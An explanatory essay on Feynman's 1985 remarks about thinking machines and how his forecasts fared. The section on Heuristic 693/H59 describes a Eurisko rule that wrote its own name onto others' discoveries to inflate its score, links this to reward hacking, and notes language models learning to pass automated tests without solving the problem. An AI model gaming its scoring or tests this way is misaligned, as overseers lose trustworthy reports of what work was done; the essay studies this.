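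In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's doctoral thesis and found his old files, including Eurisko's code, in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame recounts the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public*. Another user later got Eurisko running in a revived version of its original programming system "with almost no changes". Historians can now examine how the program worked, but repeating the 1981 result would be harder because it also depended on what Eurisko had accumulated over weeks of runs and on Lenat's decisions each morning. Lenat's later work on Xerox computers may not have survived.

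Eurisko's results outside the game were mixed. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It did make some small discoveries unrelated to the tournaments. One was a conjecture that a slow test for whether two pieces of data were equal would run faster if a quick test for identity came first. The conjecture was correct, which surprised Lenat, and it exposed a bug in the programming system. Some of what Eurisko found was therefore new to the people who built it, but they had supplied its concepts, its first heuristics and much of its judgment.

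### Heuristic 693, or H59

Lenat's article confirms Feynman's story about the heuristic that took credit, including its score. Feynman called it number 693, while Lenat called it H59 and wrote that it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created. Its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what made it so good. When they watched it run, they found that whenever a new conjecture with a high score appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson describes it as looking for the most valuable new concepts and writing its name in their MyCreator slots.

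Feynman's rule was slightly different: when assigning credit, always assign it to heuristic 693. Such a rule takes over the procedure that assigns credit, whereas H59 only falsified the information the procedure relied on.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Eurisko makes ten good discoveries every night, and each heuristic named as a discoverer gains 20 points per discovery, up to a maximum of 999. A useful heuristic starts at 600 and makes two of the ten discoveries. A useless one starts at 500, discovers nothing and signs all ten. Until one of them reaches the maximum, their scores after $n$ nights are

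$$W_{\text{useful}} = 600 + 40n, \qquad W_{\text{useless}} = 500 + 200n.$$

The useless heuristic leads 700 to 640 after one night and 900 to 680 after two, and it reaches 999 on the third. Splitting the 20 points among every heuristic named on a discovery would only delay its lead. The useful heuristic would lead 620 to 600 after the first night but trail 640 to 700 after the second.

Other things being equal, Eurisko favored heuristics with a higher Worth, so a false score distorted the ranking and also took running time away from better heuristics. Switching a heuristic off and seeing what happens would be a more reliable way to assign credit. In the example, Eurisko would lose two discoveries a night without the useful heuristic and none without the other. But such trials take much more computer time than keeping a list of names.

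Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he wrote into it. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify, a fix that Feynman did not mention.

### The rule against other rules

It is less clear what Feynman said about the other bug. In the machine-tidied transcript, the program invented a rule to ignore "every heuristic that hasn't won". In a Japanese summary of the clip, *Richard Feynman*, the rule was to ignore anything labeled as Lenat's. The summary is probably closer to what he said, because he had just explained that each new idea was labeled as coming from Lenat or from the machine, a detail that matters only if the rule used it. "Has Lenat on" also sounds much like "hasn't won".

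If so, Feynman told the story the opposite way from Lenat. In the journal article, the rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. The machine had made that rule too, and Eurisko happened to delete it as one of the first, which solved the problem. The writer Richard Forsyth, in a passage reproduced by Kenyon, embellished the story slightly by making it the very first. A rule against Lenat's heuristics would not have led to its own deletion, and in Feynman's version Lenat had to fix the bug. Feynman had heard Lenat give a talk about Eurisko, so either he misremembered the story or Lenat told it differently that day.

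### Whether the bugs showed intelligence

Feynman said that both bugs showed intelligence, and that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will get "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". He did not explain why, but the history of the fleets suggests a reason. Lenat thought Eurisko did well at Traveller partly because it had no common sense, and so had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. It searched the rules for whatever scored well and found loopholes. Its own scoring system also had loopholes, and a program that can find them in a game's rules may well find them there too.

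But a rule can exploit a loophole even if nothing in the program understands the loophole. Eurisko produced many variations, and H59 needed to appear only once, because the scoring then protected it. H59 seems clever because people recognize the fraud, but the same process also produced mutant heuristics that few people would call clever. Johnson mentions some that did little except trigger themselves over and over, leaving the program in an endless loop.

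In the lice joke, Feynman advised judging a machine by its results. H59 did badly by that standard, since it discovered nothing. It did not avoid labor either, because in his telling the program ran it all night. The rule against machine-made heuristics caused its own deletion, which is hard to describe as cunning. Feynman might answer that these were an intelligent machine's weaknesses, not its achievements, and that a less intelligent program would never have developed them. That is plausible for H59, but it does not make such weaknesses "necessary", as he called them, because two bugs in one program are weak evidence about all intelligent machines, and Lenat found a way to block the worse one.

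AI researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. H59 fits this definition. The winning fleets also exploited flaws, but they don't fit it because winning was the intended task. Lenat wrote that his goal was to win the tournament, not to break new ground in real warfare, so exploiting loopholes in the rules was acceptable. If he had wanted a program to design real warships, the crew of 101 would have counted as reward hacking too.

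The same problem can arise when developers train a language model by trial and error, scoring the programs it writes with automatic tests. The model may learn to write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the underlying problem. As with H59, the score rises even though the work has not been done. Lenat's repair, protecting the scoring code, would not help here because the model has not touched that code. Lenat could also read H59 to see what it did, but a neural network contains no such readable rule, so its developers have to work out what it has learned to do from its behavior or internal activity.

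## How the recording spread, and how its forecasts turned out

The YouTube channel Muon Ray uploaded the whole lecture on 2 June 2012 as "Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture". According to the video's description, computers had "not yet reached the complexity of human driven intelligence". Those aren't Feynman's words, and he was more hopeful, since he ended the September answer by saying that intelligent machines were getting close. Nikola Danaylov's November 2013 post and insideHPC's *Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*, from March 2014, include much the same description, which readers could easily take for a summary of Feynman's views. The insideHPC writer also called Feynman's discussion a precursor of machine learning, a compliment that later became common.

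For several years the audience was largely programmers. Users of the forum Hacker News posted the video repeatedly. Their largest discussion, in November 2018, drew 142 points and 13 comments, according to HN Theater. Most of these users recommended the video as an explanation of what a computer is. Few mentioned thinking machines, though one found it interesting that Feynman had named pattern recognition as the limitation of computers.

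The question about thinking became the focus on 26 November 2019, when Lex Clips, the second channel of the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman, posted an 18-minute excerpt titled "Richard Feynman: Can Machines Think?" that contained only the two replies. The excerpt leaves out Feynman's first mention of a file clerk, so viewers haven't heard about the clerk when Feynman says he is returning to him. Veisdal then published a partial transcript, no later than 12 December. The Japanese post *Richard Feynman* records 1,991,200 views for the excerpt on 18 November 2025, an average of about 900 a day over six years.

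More general publications covered the recording around its fortieth anniversary. Besides Open Culture, the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos published an assessment by Alvy, *Richard Feynman en 1985 sobre por qué las máquinas nunca pensarían* (2025). Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (2026) imagined him at the back of an AI product launch, wanting to ask "How do you know?". The article draws on his 1974 commencement address and a line from his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", but not on the September answer. That answer would have complicated the portrait, because Nautilus warns against mistaking performance for understanding, while Feynman in 1985 compared asking whether a machine understands with asking whether it can scratch lice. He could have held both views, since scientists may need to understand the tools they use even if those tools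 have no understanding themselves.

### What changes in the retelling

The excerpt's title merges the listener's two questions into one, although Feynman answered them differently. Open Culture went further, asking whether machines will ever "truly" think. That word invites the additions Feynman told people to leave out.

Feynman's sentences about airplanes have been distorted more subtly. Alvy quotes one line, that future machines will undoubtedly not think as people think, but stops just before "in that sense". *Can Machines THINK?* (2026), a blog post that reads as if a machine wrote it, gives the core argument as "intelligence should be judged by results, not by process", and says an airplane does not need to flap its wings. The quoted phrase fairly summarizes the lice joke, but Feynman didn't say it. The post also replaces his prediction that machines will work differently with the weaker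 claim of the Tokyo answer, that they need not work the same way.

Veisdal's transcript stops at the discussion of fingerprints, so it omits the passages involving the weather, Lenat and the second listener. It also mistakenly has Feynman propose a procedure for recognizing "a jacket" before he asks for lots of pictures of Jack.

The automated summaries introduce larger errors. *Richard Feynman's View* (2026) attributes Lenat's program to Marvin Minsky. *Richard Feynman*, a summary from September 2025, places the talk in a "dimly lit lecture hall at Caltech" and credits Lenat with three championships in a row. It also lists memory for sequences as something people do better than computers, then states that people struggle with twenty numbers while computers handle 50,000. *Can Machines THINK?* replaces the bug about ignoring certain heuristics with a program that learned to skip hard problems,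 which matches neither Feynman's story nor Lenat's.

Feynman described Lenat's spaceship game as a naval game, although the rules that made Eurisko's fleets win had nothing to do with the sea. In April 2018, a Hacker News commenter relied on Feynman's version, connecting its 100,000 little boats with defense-blog articles about small attack boats, a tactic the commenter thought Iran might use against the United States.

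### Prescient or mistaken

Veisdal admired "just how close he gets" to machine learning, and the praise rests mainly on the passage about recognizing Jack from photographs. Veisdal even heads part of it "The Bias–Variance Tradeoff", after a result in statistics. For a model that predicts numbers, the average squared error on new cases splits into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

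Bias comes from assumptions that are too simple, and variance is how much the predictions would change if the model had learned from a different sample. Feynman was discussing a different problem, how to generalize from stored pictures to new cases, and he described it well but did not describe the solution. Neither reply mentions a machine that learns to recognize faces from examples, although Feynman had taught alongside Hopfield and knew about networks that learned.

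*Richard Feynman on AI* (2025), a page labeled as AI-generated whose writer identifies itself as xAI's Grok 3, calls Feynman "remarkably prescient" for expecting intelligent machines to have humanlike flaws. It bases this on Lenat's two bugs and Feynman's closing remark about necessary weaknesses. The page lists biased text, confident errors and programs that exploit glitches in games as modern equivalents. Only the last closely resembles H59, because a model that repeats a stereotype from its training text has not found a way around its scoring. The list therefore makes Feynman's remark look more specific than it was.

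The same page faults him for calling fingerprint matching "utterly impractical". In the transcript, the next words are "almost at the present time", and Feynman adds that he doesn't know how far the work has progressed but that "they're going fast". The page also says that he was skeptical of broad machine intelligence. However, he told the second listener that it was hard to name anything a computer would never do.

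Alvy makes a milder version of this mistake, writing that Feynman was wrong to call recognition impossible for the systems of the time, then excusing him because hardware was so limited. But Feynman was describing the limits of 1985. The Japanese post is harsher and says that even Feynman entirely failed to foresee the thinking ability of today's AI. It doesn't tie this claim to a passage, but the claim has some support, because neither reply anticipates a machine that learns from human writing and can then discuss almost anything.

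### The forecasts, one by one

Much of the disagreement disappears once Feynman's predictions are separated from his descriptions of what was hard in 1985.

| Subject | What Feynman said in 1985 | Was it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Machines would someday beat any human | Yes, though one transcript has "possibly" |
| Weather | Machines might someday forecast better than people | Yes, a cautious one |
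| Go | Programs were poor; engineers should make a good one | No, a challenge |
| Faces | Nobody knew how to make a computer recognize them "yet" | No, though "yet" is hopeful |
| Fingerprints | Matching was almost possible but too slow | No, though he noted fast progress |
| New ideas | It was hard to name anything computers would never do | No |

**Chess.** IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the contest between people and machines is long over. The free program Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, according to the announcement of its version 18 in January 2026. On the best hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second. Version 19, released later in the year, gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, as Stockfish reports. The expected score of a player with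 a lead of $d$ points is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so a lead of 44 means taking about 56% of the points. Feynman was right about chess, and partly right about how machines would do it. Stockfish still examines vastly more positions than a master does, but since 2020 it has also used a small neural network to judge them.

Computers took about thirty years to meet the Go challenge Feynman set in Tokyo. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2026 the best programs are far stronger than any professional. Feynman had identified the obstacle correctly. AlphaGo succeeded by using neural networks, rather than a deeper search of every move, to pick out promising moves and judge positions, which is close to the pattern recognition he thought engineers lacked.

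The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs by having them search for one face among millions. In 2019, with good portrait photos and a gallery of 12 million people, the most accurate programs failed to rank the right person first in about one search in a thousand. Aging, facial injuries and poor images caused most of the remaining errors. For at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with such a low score that a human had to decide whether the match was correct. NIST also described recognizing a face across a 90-degree change of viewpoint, an extreme case of Feynman's example of a tilted head, as a milestone that researchers had long sought.

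In later tests, programs have also had to limit false matches. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, when set to produce a false match in one of every thousand searches for someone not in the gallery. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every type of mugshot search in NIST's latest evaluation, including one against 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors on photos from visa and border checks by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

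No person could search through 12 million faces, so Open Culture is right that machines now do better than people on this task. But Feynman's examples were recognizing Jane by her walk and Jack by the back of his head, and a test of mugshots doesn't measure either ability.

**Fingerprints.** Alvy writes that a computer can now compare even a partial fingerprint with millions of others in less time than it takes to drink a coffee, and that phones match prints in milliseconds. Phone matching is easier, because the phone compares a finger pressed on a sensor with a few stored prints from a cooperative owner. Feynman's clerk had to deal with dirt, pressure and awkward angles, as police do with prints from crime scenes. Computers also search for candidate matches to crime-scene prints, but human examiners commonly still make the final comparison. Computers have therefore solved the problem of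 speed that Feynman complained about and taken over much, but not all, of the clerk's work.

In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, Feynman first says that people can easily make machines that forecast the weather better than people do, then weakens this to "maybe not today, but someday". He reasons that forecasters look for similar conditions in old records, add some physics and "hocus-pocus", and have to finish in time. A three-day forecast is useless if it takes three days to make. A faster machine could compare more cases and include more variables.

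Hurricanes now provide a direct test. Google DeepMind's model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks this one among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on their strength. This is a demanding comparison, because the experts who write the official forecasts can consult the AI models first.

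Feynman's forecast came true for the paths of hurricanes, but his qualification, "We will have, however, given it the procedure," held up less well. DeepMind's engineers gave their model a design, a goal and records of past weather, and it learned from these how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. That is closer to his image of searching old records than to following a procedure somebody wrote down.

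**New ideas.** The machine proofs Feynman mentioned were in geometry. In the autumn of 2026, computers went far beyond them. An OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, noted that only three years earlier the company was saying its models were good at grade-school math. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

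Whether the machines did this "by themselves" still depends, as Feynman said, on what the words mean. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) explains that the model behind the October manuscripts received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made headway on roughly 9% of them, with far less help than Eurisko had from Lenat. People chose the problems, and a skeptic can fairly say that answering a famous question is different from thinking of one worth asking. But a proof that settles a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations has to contain ideas they did not have.

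Feynman's advice to look at the result also suits mathematics. About 45% of the October papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The check works the same way whether or not the model understood anything.

### Better than anybody

Feynman complained that people want a machine "to be better than anybody, not just better than us". Veisdal treats this remark as an example of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once it works. Feynman's complaint is different, because his listeners kept the same task but wanted the machine to beat a stronger opponent.

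People still compare machines with exceptional humans, in one case with Feynman himself. Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* argues that a superintelligent AI would be "utterly incapable" of noticing things as he noticed the wobble of a spinning plate that a student had tossed in a canteen. Very few people could do that either.

In other areas, the remark is out of date. Stockfish's developers test it against its previous version because no human opponent is strong enough for a useful test. NIST ranks face recognition programs against one another. In mathematics, machines are now judged on problems that nobody had solved. Feynman thought it unfair to demand that a machine match the best person at everything, but doubters are no longer the only people who set that goal. As Alvy points out, the AI industry is now working toward it.

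It is sometimes fair to ask for the best. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coastal town want the most accurate forecast available, so it doesn't matter to them that a model predicts the weather better than the average resident.

Some current critics have a different complaint, which setting a higher standard would not resolve. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't reason as humans do and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. People who pass an exam can usually do related things too, so a high score is good evidence of a person's wider ability. If machines get their answers by other means, as Feynman expected, the same score may be weaker evidence of what else they can do. His prediction that machines would not think like people is therefore a reason to be careful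 with his advice to judge them by their results, at least when the results come from tests designed for people.
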